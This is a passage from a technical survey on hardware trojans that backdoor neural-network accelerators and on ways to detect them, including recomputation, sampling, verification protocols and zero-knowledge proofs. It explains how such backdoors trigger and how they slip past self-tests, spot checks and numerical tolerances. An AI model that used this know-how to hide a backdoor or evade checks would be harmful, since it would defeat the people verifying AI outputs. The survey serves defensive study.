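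They applied this idea to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Their trojan fixes most of the generator's internal bits, so that its output depends on as few as 32 random bits and an attacker has only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. The output still passes standard statistical tests and the chip's built-in self-test, which gives the circuit a fixed input and compares a short checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the altered output still has the expected checksum.

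A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal such changes. They tested this on a specially made chip whose circuits differed only in their dopants. Differently doped areas varied in brightness, and the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. However, they had to photograph the layer of contacts just above the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* adds that getting images of this quality across an entire chip would probably be expensive and difficult.

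Dopant changes are probably less useful for an AI backdoor than for weakening encryption. They can disable or alter existing transistors but can't add new ones, and both the stop-sign trojan and HAMLOCK need extra circuitry.

### Have there been any real cases?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a hardware trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. The best-known such claim about any chip dates from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses. They extracted a secret key that gave access to undocumented functions and could defeat the chip's protection against reading or changing its configuration. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having built in a way to bypass its customers' security. Other researchers thought the functions were more likely left over from factory testing than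 put there for sabotage.

The dispute is mainly about whether the designer meant harm, since an undocumented function can be dangerous either way. Nobody showed that a foundry or another outsider had altered the circuit.

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware trojan, so they evidently didn't include this case. They counted 199 papers from 2012 alone that mentioned hardware trojans or malicious hardware. The abstract of the extended version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) still reports no known cases in practice.

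The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that these attacks are rare. Few customers take chips apart, and a trojan that activates rarely could look like an ordinary fault. Governments that find one may also keep it secret.

### Are these attacks likely?

The main argument that trojans are unlikely is that attackers have easier options, such as poisoning the training data, editing the model file or changing weights in memory. An attacker often has to insert a trojan years before using it and can't easily correct a mistake afterwards. Becker and colleagues thought the biggest practical obstacles were understanding the design and learning how the manufacturer would test it. A foundry caught inserting a trojan would also risk losing its customers.

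However, the attack may not need a whole company's cooperation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* argues that one person with access to the design files could swap a few cells, and normal production would then carry the change into every chip. Many people have this access because the supply chain is long. The trojan would also pass software checks, so it would be most useful against targets that rely on them.

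The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on the target. An ordinary company has more reason to worry about its model files, firmware and cloud access than about its chips. A military or critical-infrastructure operator with well-protected software could face a state willing to spend years on a single attack.

### Reducing the number of parties to trust

Buyers with enough influence over how a chip is made can avoid relying on some of the companies involved.

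| Measure | Party it removes from the trusted computing base | Parties the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | The original designer, if independent experts review the design thoroughly | Reviewers, design software, foundry |
| Trusted foundry | Outside foundries | The chosen foundry, designer, block suppliers, design software |
| Split manufacturing | The first foundry, but only in part | The second foundry, designer, block suppliers, design software |

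An open design lets outsiders read the code and run their own verification tools, as Hasan and colleagues did with Nvidia's accelerator. But reviewers could miss a well-hidden trojan, and the buyer still needs evidence that the finished chip matches the published design. Comparing images of the chip with the layout generated from the reviewed code could provide some of that evidence. Loading an open design onto an FPGA reduces reliance on the foundry, but the buyer still has to trust the software that generates the bitstream.

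A trusted foundry is one that the buyer, often a government, has vetted and supervises. The United States has run a trusted foundry programme for defence chips since the early 2000s. Using a trusted foundry guards against changes by an unknown manufacturer, but not against a trojan already in the design. It also limits the buyer to the processes that vetted foundries offer, which may not include the most advanced ones.

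In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second, trusted foundry adds the upper layers. The first foundry never receives the complete wiring plan, so it can't easily tell which transistors do what. It can still damage circuits at random, and it may be able to guess some of the missing connections because designers usually place connected cells close together. An accelerator's regular layout could make guessing easier.

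All three measures have to be in place before manufacture, so someone who buys a finished GPU can't apply any of them and would have to check the chip's outputs instead of its circuits.

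## Recomputing results on a second machine

A buyer who can't examine a chip's circuits can check its answers by running the same model on the same input on a second machine and comparing the results. The buyer doesn't need a circuit diagram or a guess about the trigger. However, the buyer needs some reason to trust the second machine, and the check covers only inputs that are run on both machines.

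### What a comparison can reveal

A discrepancy between the chip and a software run doesn't reveal the trigger. Warnecke and colleagues, who suggested this comparison, add that nobody yet has suitable methods for using it to identify a backdoor. No published experiment appears to have tried it on their tampered chip or on HAMLOCK's, so we can only infer what it would find from how the attacks work.

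Once loaded, the stop-sign trojan replaces weights for every image. If e_i is the change to the weight between neuron i and the attacker's class, and a_i is the neuron's activation, the score for that class changes by

Σ e_i·a_i

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trojan raises one weight by 0.08. On an ordinary image the neuron's activation is 2, so the score rises by 0.16, too little to change a label that leads by 5. With the trigger, the activation is 100 and the score rises by 8, which is enough. On the ordinary image, comparing exact scores could reveal the swap even though the labels match.

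Some ordinary images will show no difference in scores, because the affected neurons are inactive or the chip rounds its scores to 8-bit integers. But even if only one image in ten shows a difference, comparing scores on 50 images would reveal the swap 99.5% of the time. If the swap changes the label of one ordinary image in 1,000, comparing only labels on the same 50 images would reveal it less than 5% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 images. The buyer also has to repeat the test during the chip's working life, since an attacker may load the replacement weights at any time.

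HAMLOCK's circuit changes the scores only when the trigger is present. On every other image, the chip computes exactly what the altered model file describes, so comparing exact values is no better than comparing labels. A customer who still has the original model could do better by comparing the chip's scores with that model's, because the manufacturer's changes to the weights would probably alter some scores on ordinary images.

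| Attack | Exact values on ordinary inputs | Labels on ordinary inputs | Labels on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced weights, once loaded, or weights changed in memory | Often differ | Rarely differ | Usually differ |
| HAMLOCK, compared with the altered file | Same | Same | Usually differ |
| Counter that has not reached its limit | Same | Same | No trigger in the input |
| Backdoor in the model file itself | Same | Same | Same |

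The last row assumes that both machines use the same file, so both reproduce the backdoor. The machines should not share a compiler either, because a compiler that adds a backdoor could add it to both programs.

### Sampling live traffic

To catch a circuit that acts only on triggered inputs, the operator has to recompute requests from live use. If the operator recomputes a random share q of all requests, and the attacker successfully uses the backdoor k times, the probability of catching at least one use is

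P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share of requests recomputed | 1 use | 10 uses | 100 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Recomputing 1% of requests works well against an attacker who uses the backdoor hundreds of times, but it misses a single use 99% of the time. One use may be all the attacker needs, for example to make one car ignore a stop sign or to make an AI agent run one destructive command. To catch a single use with 95% probability, the operator must recompute 95% of requests. The operator must also hold back each answer until its check finishes, or the check will detect the attack only after the damage is done.

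Operators can recompute less by choosing what to check based on how much harm an error could do. A company could recompute every agent action that moves money or deletes data, and only a small sample of the rest. This is harder in a car, where almost every camera frame could matter and the second machine has to fit in the vehicle.

The choice of which requests to recompute must also be unpredictable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies how customers can check companies that run language models for them. It notes that spot checks are easiest at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose its highest-scoring word. A dishonest company could therefore run the full model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others. A trojan could evade checks in a similar way if test requests looked different from real ones, so it is safer to choose requests after the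 chip has answered them.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used random checks of this kind when training a language model partly on computers that its developers did not control. The owners of those computers couldn't tell which outputs the developers would check. They received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, so they could expect to lose more than they gained by cheating. That incentive is weaker against a hardware trojan, because the company running the chip may be a victim of the attack, and whoever inserted the trojan loses no payment when a check fails.

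### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing exact values is simple only if two honest machines produce the same values. With floating-point numbers they often don't, because rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

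In a language model, such a difference can change one word, which then affects every later word. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although the software always chose the highest-scoring word. Thinking Machines Lab, the company that ran the test, traced the problem mainly to server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers.

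The company wrote replacement routines that calculate in the same order for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave identical results in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of the server software SGLang later reduced to about 34%. The overhead varies widely between operations and implementations. *CoRun* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 36.2 times for a single matrix multiplication, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that the overhead of DeepSeek's own routines is negligible.

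Other designs do not change the fast routines. *CoRun* and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the shape of the batch fixed, which wastes computation when few requests arrive. *LLM-42* (2026) runs the fast version first, then checks the result and backtracks if it differs from the reproducible one. An operator can limit this to the requests that need it. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies that a request gets the same result however the server batches it, under stated assumptions about the system.

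*EigenAI* (2026) relies on exact agreement to settle disputes, because if honest machines could differ by even one bit, a mismatch would no longer prove that anyone had cheated. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that the replacement routines guarantee identical results only on the same type of device with the same software. A second machine with the same type of chip may contain the same trojan and give the same wrong answer.

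Comparing results from two identical chips could still reveal replacement weights that an attacker loaded into only one of them, or a bit that flipped in one machine's memory. To detect a trojan active in both, the auditor needs a different type of chip that can reproduce the first one's rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that repeating a GPU's work on an ordinary processor is difficult because Nvidia doesn't specify how its matrix circuits round numbers, handle extremely small values or order their additions.

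Integer arithmetic avoids most of this difficulty, because the order of additions doesn't affect an integer total unless it exceeds the available range. The stop-sign accelerator uses 8-bit integers, so software that copied its rounding rules should exactly match a chip that hasn't been tampered with, and any difference would be worth investigating.

That difference might still be accidental, because chips occasionally produce wrong results without any error message. Manufacturing defects, wear and radiation can all cause these silent errors. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they were finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines.

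Repeating the failed request helps separate the possible causes. If the error disappears, it was probably a passing fault, although a trojan that counts predictions could behave the same way. If the error recurs on only one chip, that chip may be defective, or an attacker may have loaded replacement weights into it alone. An error that recurs on every chip of one design points to the design or its software. The operator should keep the input each time because it may contain the trigger. Covering parts of the image one at a time might show which part causes the mismatch.

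### Allowing for numerical noise

When exact agreement is impractical, the verifier has to decide how much disagreement is normal. Several recent methods do this for language models and other large networks, and they differ in which values they compare.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses only the model's output. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token i a score s_i, and the software adds random noise n_i, multiplied by the temperature T, before choosing the token with the highest total:

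z_i = s_i + T·n_i

If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the tests, honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens. When the provider's token c differs from the verifier's token v, the verifier calculates the difference between their totals, z_v − z_c. If v's total is 9.1 and c's is 9.0, the two tokens were almost tied and rounding probably explains the mismatch, but if c's total is 2.0, there must be another explanation.

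The verifier averages these differences over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with results from trusted hardware. It can feed the finished text through the model in one pass, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them again.

Averaging suits the faults Karvonen and colleagues had in mind, such as a provider secretly running a compressed model. The rarest fault they simulated affected 1% of tokens. A trojan might change one answer in a million, which would barely move an average. The method also caps extreme differences so that a few outliers don't dominate the result, and this would shrink the evidence from a single backdoored answer. Someone looking for trojans should therefore examine the largest individual differences as well. Karvonen and colleagues found that measures emphasising rare, large differences worked better for some of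 their simulated bugs.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead of tokens. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The verifier feeds the provider's text through its own copy of the model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, and there are also limits on smaller differences. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered prompt produced at least 67.

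Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the prompt or the weights are much harder to detect. The slight differences that a few replaced weights cause on ordinary inputs would also fall within the limit of 38, so comparing exact values loses most of its advantage.

TOPLOC could also miss changes made after the activations it records. The stop-sign trojan replaces weights in the final layer and HAMLOCK changes the final scores, both after that point. If a similar circuit made a language model choose the wrong token, the verifier would feed that token into its own copy of the model and get matching activations. TOPLOC would pass the answer, but Token-DiFR could flag the token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining their Token-DiFR test with Activation-DiFR, their compressed record of activations, for applications that need the most confidence.

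Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. They measured how much honest results varied across four types of GPU. If a challenger recomputes an answer and finds too large a difference, the provider divides the network into parts and the challenger picks the first part whose output is wrong. The two repeat this until one operation remains, which takes three rounds with 1,000 operations and ten parts per round. For a suspected trojan, that operation would show which layer to investigate.

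The researchers also tested attackers who changed the intermediate values as much as the tolerances allowed. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured tolerances, even after the researchers made them three times looser. Against looser limits based only on the theory of rounding, up to 2.4% succeeded. This is the closest published test to a trojan that corrupts arithmetic, and it suggests that changing an answer usually requires a larger disturbance than ordinary rounding produces. But TAO accepts every answer that nobody challenges, so if a trojan were triggered only once, the altered answer would pass unless someone happened to recompute it.

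| Method | What the verifier compares | Reported accuracy | Cost | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Output tokens | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation, within 300 tokens | None for the provider; one pass through the model for the verifier | Lower precision, wrong seed or temperature, sampling bugs |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation, with 2 tokens | Extra data with each answer, 25–75% less than earlier methods | Lower precision |
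| TOPLOC | Largest activations in the last hidden layer | No false alarms or misses | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token; 81 milliseconds to check | Different models, prompts and precision |
| TAO | Results of individual operations | No false alarms and no successful attacks with measured tolerances | 0.3% more delay for the provider; a second run for the challenger | Deliberate changes to intermediate values |

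All four methods assume a dishonest or careless provider. None of the reported tests used a chip with a hardware trojan, so the accuracy figures don't show how often these methods would detect one. Differences between uncompromised machines can also hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from several GPU set-ups as normal, the standard version of Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect the smallest faults in one of the three models.

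Each method also needs a machine that the verifier trusts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers recompute parts of the work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and allow for rounding differences. The result then depends on the processor's protections, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections on server chips.

### Chips from different suppliers

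A buyer who trusts no single supplier can run each request on chips from several. If two chips disagree, the buyer knows that something is wrong but not which chip is at fault. With three, the system can accept the majority answer and keep working. The buyer then has to trust only the part that compares the answers, which can be very simple, and assume that no two suppliers' chips have the same trojan. Comparing answers also catches backdoors that depend on rounding, such as the attack by Möller, Imgrund and colleagues that gives an input different labels on different GPUs.

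Running everything two or three times multiplies the cost of hardware and electricity. Yao and colleagues consider this too expensive for large models. Checks that need less than a full second run may suit such models better. For a small traffic-sign classifier, a second chip might be affordable. Different chips round differently, so the comparison must either allow small differences in the outputs or use only the predicted labels. Comparing labels is enough to expose HAMLOCK when the trigger appears, but untampered chips will sometimes give different labels to an image close to the boundary between two classes.

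Accelerators from different companies may not be independent, because the companies may license the same circuit block, use the same design software or send their designs to the same foundry. If both accelerators contain the same tampered loading circuit and an attacker loads equivalent replacement weights into each, both could produce the same wrong label, which would then win the vote. A buyer would need to know where the blocks in each chip came from, which suppliers often keep confidential. An older or simpler processor from a separate supply chain may make a better reference than a competing accelerator, even if it can check only a small sample.

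In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues calculated what comparing outputs can guarantee when one dishonest manufacturer makes every copy of a circuit. The buyer tests each copy up to T times, then connects the copies to a small trusted circuit that compares their outputs. With 12 copies, the buyer will almost certainly detect trojans that corrupt more than roughly one output in T. The researchers conjecture that two copies are enough.

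No scheme of this simple kind can do much better, because all the copies can make the same mistake on the same rare inputs. Suppose a manufacturer supplies two copies that both fail on one input in 10 million, and the buyer tests each a million times. The probability that both pass is

(1 − 10^(−7))^2,000,000 ≈ 82%

After that, the copies always agree, even when they are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the same distribution. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign breaks this assumption by making the rare input appear at will. The result is reassuring about the overall number of errors, but it doesn't rule out a targeted backdoor.

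### Random test lengths

Varying the length of tests works better against trojans that count. Suppose that the testers secretly draw a number t between 1 and T, with every value equally likely, and stop after t predictions. The chip then makes n predictions in service. A counter set to N passes the test and activates in service only if

t < N ≤ t + n

At most n of the T possible values of t meet this condition, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most n/T. If T is 10 million and the chip makes 100,000 predictions in service, this upper limit is 1%.

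*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016), summarised by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses this idea to give a much stronger guarantee. The design has k groups of three circuits. The testers draw a separate random test length for each circuit, and the device returns the answer that most groups give. The chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially as k grows, provided the device stops after fewer than T/2 uses.

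This limit could be acceptable for a device that uses its chip well below full speed. Suppose the chip can process 2,000 images a second in a laboratory, and testing may take up to 30 days. T is then about 5.2 billion. A camera that sends the chip 30 images a second would take 1,000 days to reach half that number. For an accelerator that runs constantly at full speed, 30 days of testing would allow only 15 days of use. The calculation also assumes that the trojan counts predictions. If it counted clock cycles or elapsed time instead, supplying images faster during testing would not make it trigger any sooner.

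Random test lengths don't protect against a trigger in the image, so the design also hides the input. A trusted circuit splits each input into three shares that look random on their own and gives one to each circuit in a group of three, so no circuit receives the trigger intact. The three circuits then compute the answer together without revealing their shares to one another.

Buyers can't apply this protection to ordinary accelerators, because the manufacturer has to build circuits for the joint calculation. Chakraborty and colleagues note that these are much more complex than the original circuit. In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues later studied how to build such a device. Even their version needs some trusted gates, and whether it is practical depends on the performance those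 gates allow.

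## Mathematical proofs that an untrusted chip computed correctly

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, which a trusted processor can check with far less work than repeating them would take. Other methods cover whole networks by making the untrusted machine produce a proof along with each answer.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a chip receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The verifier draws a list of n random numbers, r, and compares

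A(Br) with Cr

The verifier multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and separately C by r, so it never calculates AB. If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977.

The check uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, so that a total wraps round to 0 when it reaches p. Take p = 101 and, with semicolons separating the rows,

A = (1 2; 3 1), B = (2 1; 1 3), AB = (4 7; 7 6)

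A tampered chip changes the last entry from 6 to 8 and returns C = (4 7; 7 8). The verifier draws r = (3, 5). Br is (11, 18), so A(Br) is (47, 51), but Cr is (47, 61). The second numbers differ, so the verifier rejects C. The alteration adds 2 times the second random number to the second entry of Cr, so the check would miss it only if that random number were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any error. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d_j and the other entries in its row d_1 to d_n. The check can pass only if

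d_1·r_1 + d_2·r_2 + … + d_n·r_n = 0 (mod p)

If every random number except r_j is fixed, exactly one of the p possible values of r_j satisfies the equation, because p is prime and d_j isn't zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, and repeating the check k times with new random numbers reduces this to at most 1/p^k.

Running Freivalds' check on every request almost certainly catches a wrong answer, however rare such errors are, whereas recomputing only a sample of requests can miss it.

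The check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. For n = 4,096, multiplying A and B in the ordinary way takes 2n³ operations, or about 1.4 × 10^11. The check takes 6n², or about 10^8, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

The chip must not have access to r before it returns C. With r = (3, 5), it could change the second row of C from (7 6) to (12 3), and Cr would still be (47, 51). The check also needs exact arithmetic, because rounding differences between floating-point machines would make correct results fail.

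### Checking a GPU from inside an enclave

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied Freivalds' check to complete image classifiers. The verifier is an enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor, and the untrusted machine is a GPU in the same computer. For each layer, the enclave sends the input to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights and returns the result. The enclave checks the result and applies the non-linear function itself. If a check fails, the enclave stops without returning an answer.

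The non-linear functions are hard to check but take little computation, only about 1.5% of the total in VGG-16, the network used in the stop-sign attack.

Slalom gets exact arithmetic by multiplying the weights and inputs by 256 and rounding them to whole numbers. It computes modulo a prime just below 2^24, which is large enough that no value in the tested networks wraps around. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

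Classifying one image at a time needs a further step. The GPU then calculates y = xW, where x is a single list of numbers and W is the layer's weight matrix. Multiplying W by a random list would cost the enclave as much as calculating y itself. But the weights stay the same from one image to the next, so the enclave can draw a secret list s, calculate t = Ws once, and check every later result by comparing

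y·s with x·t

The final layer of the stop-sign model has 1,024 inputs and 43 outputs, so calculating y takes 44,032 multiplications, while checking it takes 1,067. The enclave also no longer has to store the weights, which reduced its memory needs for VGG-16 from 550 to 36 megabytes.

Nobody appears to have tried this on a tampered accelerator, but it should work against the trojans described earlier. The enclave calculates t from the original weights, so if the chip uses different ones, y and x will almost certainly fail the check on any image where the change affects the result. A circuit that raises a final score, as in HAMLOCK, would also fail, provided the enclave checks the last layer and picks the label itself.

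Tramèr and Boneh ran each check twice, so the chance of a wrong GPU result going undetected in a 50-layer network was less than one in 22 billion. On a desktop Intel processor with SGX and an Nvidia Titan XP, Slalom processed images about 20 times as fast as the enclave alone for VGG-16, and 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast for MobileNet, which does less arithmetic per layer. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed. These figures date from 2018, when an SGX enclave had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and are a poor guide to current hardware.

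Slalom's guarantee also depends on the enclave, and the attacks on SGX described earlier would let someone with access to the server undermine it.

### Proofs for a whole network

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) lets a client check an untrusted server's results without an enclave, so the client needs to trust only its own computer. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the results and then answers a series of random questions about how it calculated them.

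The questions follow a procedure called sumcheck, which verifies a claim about a long sum. Take the function

G(u, v) = 2u + v + 3uv

and suppose the server claims that its values add up to 9 when u and v each take the values 0 and 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6.)

1. The server adds up the values for v = 0 and v = 1, leaves u open, and sends the result, H(u) = 7u + 1.
2. The client checks that H(0) + H(1) = 1 + 8 = 9. It then draws a random number for u, say 4. Since H(4) = 29, the server must now show that G(4, 0) + G(4, 1) = 29.
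3. The server sends G with u = 4, which is K(v) = 13v + 8. The client checks that K(0) + K(1) = 8 + 21 = 29 and draws a random number for v, say 5.
4. The client calculates G(4, 5) = 73 for itself and checks that K(5) is also 73.

If the server had falsely claimed a sum of 10, it would have had to send a different H, such as 8u + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so they almost always differ at a random u, which leaves the server with another false claim to defend. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

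Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. SafetyNets starts with a claim about the network's output, uses sumcheck to turn it into a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until the claim is about the input, which the client already has.

The method works only on additions and multiplications. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore replaced common activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, with squaring. Repeated squaring produces very large numbers, so they needed primes of 61 or 127 bits even for networks of three or four layers.

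Within these limits, generating the proofs for a speech recognition network added only 5% to the server's running time. The client checked the results 8 to 82 times as fast as it could have run the network, depending on the batch size, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a billion. The proof holds however much computing power the server has. But a customer who has already bought a standard model would have to replace its non-linear functions and probably retrain it, and any earlier backdoor scan would have been of a different model.

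### A slow trusted chip and a fast untrusted one

In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2015) built a similar proof system into hardware designs. A fast chip from an advanced, untrusted foundry does the calculation and proves each result to a slow verifier chip from an older, trusted foundry. They found that this system could match or beat a trusted chip working alone on some calculations.

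The verifier checks the result of every calculation instead of looking for a trojan, so it protects against any change the foundry makes to the fast chip, including changes that testing, measurement and imaging would miss.

The researchers' system, Zebra, has a narrow range of uses. It outperformed the trusted chip working alone only when the fast chip's manufacturing process was more than a decade ahead and the calculation involved tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Most comparisons paired a 350-nanometre verifier with a 7-nanometre prover, the chip that produces the proofs. Zebra's largest advantage was two- to threefold, on a mathematical transform used in signal processing. Even when it matched the trusted chip, it needed orders of magnitude more resources than using the fast chip without proofs.

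The results come from synthesis software, simulations and a cost model rather than a manufactured chip, and none involves a neural network. Zebra would suit networks with ReLU poorly because it handles comparisons inefficiently. Wahby and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who trusts a modern processor would probably do better to run the whole calculation on it.

The fast chip must also have no way to affect the verifier except through the agreed connection, and no link to any other part of the device. The researchers suggest this isolation may require separate power supplies and shielding. Zebra's verifier also needs fresh data prepared in advance, which the operator receives on a hard drive from time to time.

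One verifier design can check many calculations, because the details of each calculation are in the prepared data and not in the circuit. A customer could therefore update a model without replacing the trusted chip.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In Slalom and SafetyNets, both sides have the model's weights. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps its weights secret, so customers can't run these checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights.

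The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and can't later produce different weights that match it. For each request, the provider proves that it has weights matching the commitment and a full set of intermediate values leading from the customer's input to the answer. The customer has to check that the commitment matches that of the intended model. *NanoZK* (2026) includes this step in its protocol. An independent laboratory that scans a secret model for backdoors should therefore calculate the commitment from the file it scans.

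Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that most provers for large models use sumcheck for matrix multiplications and lookups for everything else. A lookup shows that a pair of numbers appears in a table of valid inputs and outputs. Lookups are used for functions such as the exponentials in a language model, which would take many additions and multiplications to build.

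ReLU can do without a table of pairs. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe how the prover instead supplies extra values that establish the sign of the input. For example, it could supply a bit b, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, and a size m. It then proves that

- b is 0 or 1
- the input equals (2b − 1)·m
- m lies in a table of the numbers from 0 to 32,767

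and the output is b times the input. For an input of −7, b = 0 and m = 7 satisfy all three conditions, and the output is 0. To pass −7 off as positive, the prover would need m = −7. Modulo a large prime, that is p − 7, which isn't in the table.

Quantisation needs similar treatment. Provers convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, and multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. If both have a scale of 256, the network has to divide the product by 256 and round it before the next layer. The prover can show that it rounded 1,234 down to 4 correctly by writing

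1,234 = 4 × 256 + 210

and proving with a lookup that the remainder, 210, lies between 0 and 255.

The proof therefore covers the integer version of the model. If the provider answers customers with a faster floating-point version and proves the integer one separately, the two could give different answers, so the customer should accept only the answer the proof covers.

### Proving time compared with ordinary inference

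Sanjaya and colleagues timed GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. It took 94.55 milliseconds to process 64 tokens. Proving the result on the same machine with zkGPT, a system published in 2025, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long, and used 240.5 gigabytes of memory.

zkComposer splits the network into parts, proves their computations in parallel and uses shared commitments to show that each part starts from the values the previous one produced. It was up to 6.84 times as fast as zkGPT. Even at that speed, the proof for 64 tokens would take more than 20 seconds.

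The following figures are for other systems. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports those for zkPyTorch, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports those for zkLLM on Llama-2, and Xia and colleagues report the rest.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch (2025) | VGG-16 | 2.2 s per image | – |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 s per token | – |
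| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s per inference | 183 kB |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for a 2,048-token prompt | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34 s per token at best | – |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | 0.30 s per token | – |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

The systems used different hardware, security levels and input lengths, so the table gives only a rough idea of their relative speed. DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated text at once, while zkLLM's 803 seconds cover a single pass over the prompt, which produces one new token.

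Attestable's figure of 53 tokens a second on a single H100 is far better than the others and would make proofs fast enough for a chatbot. However, it comes from a company blog post that, as Xia and colleagues point out, has not been peer reviewed. Until someone reproduces it, the peer-reviewed results for much smaller models are a safer guide.

Checking a proof takes much less time than generating it, for example 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2 and 1 to 3.7 seconds for DeepProve. That is still too slow for a car's camera.

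Proofs are slow partly because they use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips get their speed from 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. The prover also has to keep every intermediate value and commit to many of them. Xia and colleagues found that no single step dominates in all systems, so a chip that speeds up one step may help little overall. Of the 20 proof accelerators they reviewed, only three had been tested on machine learning, all on image networks.

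*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined sells proofs of inference as a product. It judges such proofs to be orders of magnitude too costly for commercial use with the largest models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a slightly more optimistic assessment, describing systems such as DeepProve as increasingly practical but still at an early stage.

Proofs can take less computation if they offer weaker guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checks a proof of about 3.4 megabytes in 12 milliseconds. But the proof reveals only the neurons along a path through the network. This may be enough to expose a provider that runs a different model, but a trojan that replaces 30 weights could easily leave the checked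 neurons unchanged.

### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods show that g equals f on the input the verifier checked, apart from a tiny chance of error. How much this helps depends on where the backdoor is. The answers below follow from how the methods work, since none of the published tests used a chip with a backdoor trojan.

| Source of the wrong answer | Would the check catch it? |
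|---|---|
| Weights replaced in the accelerator or changed in its memory | Yes, whenever they change the result |
| Circuit that alters the final scores | Yes, if the check covers the scores |
| Operations added by a compiler | Yes, if the verifier works from the original model file |
| Backdoor activated by quantisation | No, if the verifier uses the same quantised weights |
| Backdoor in the original weights | No |

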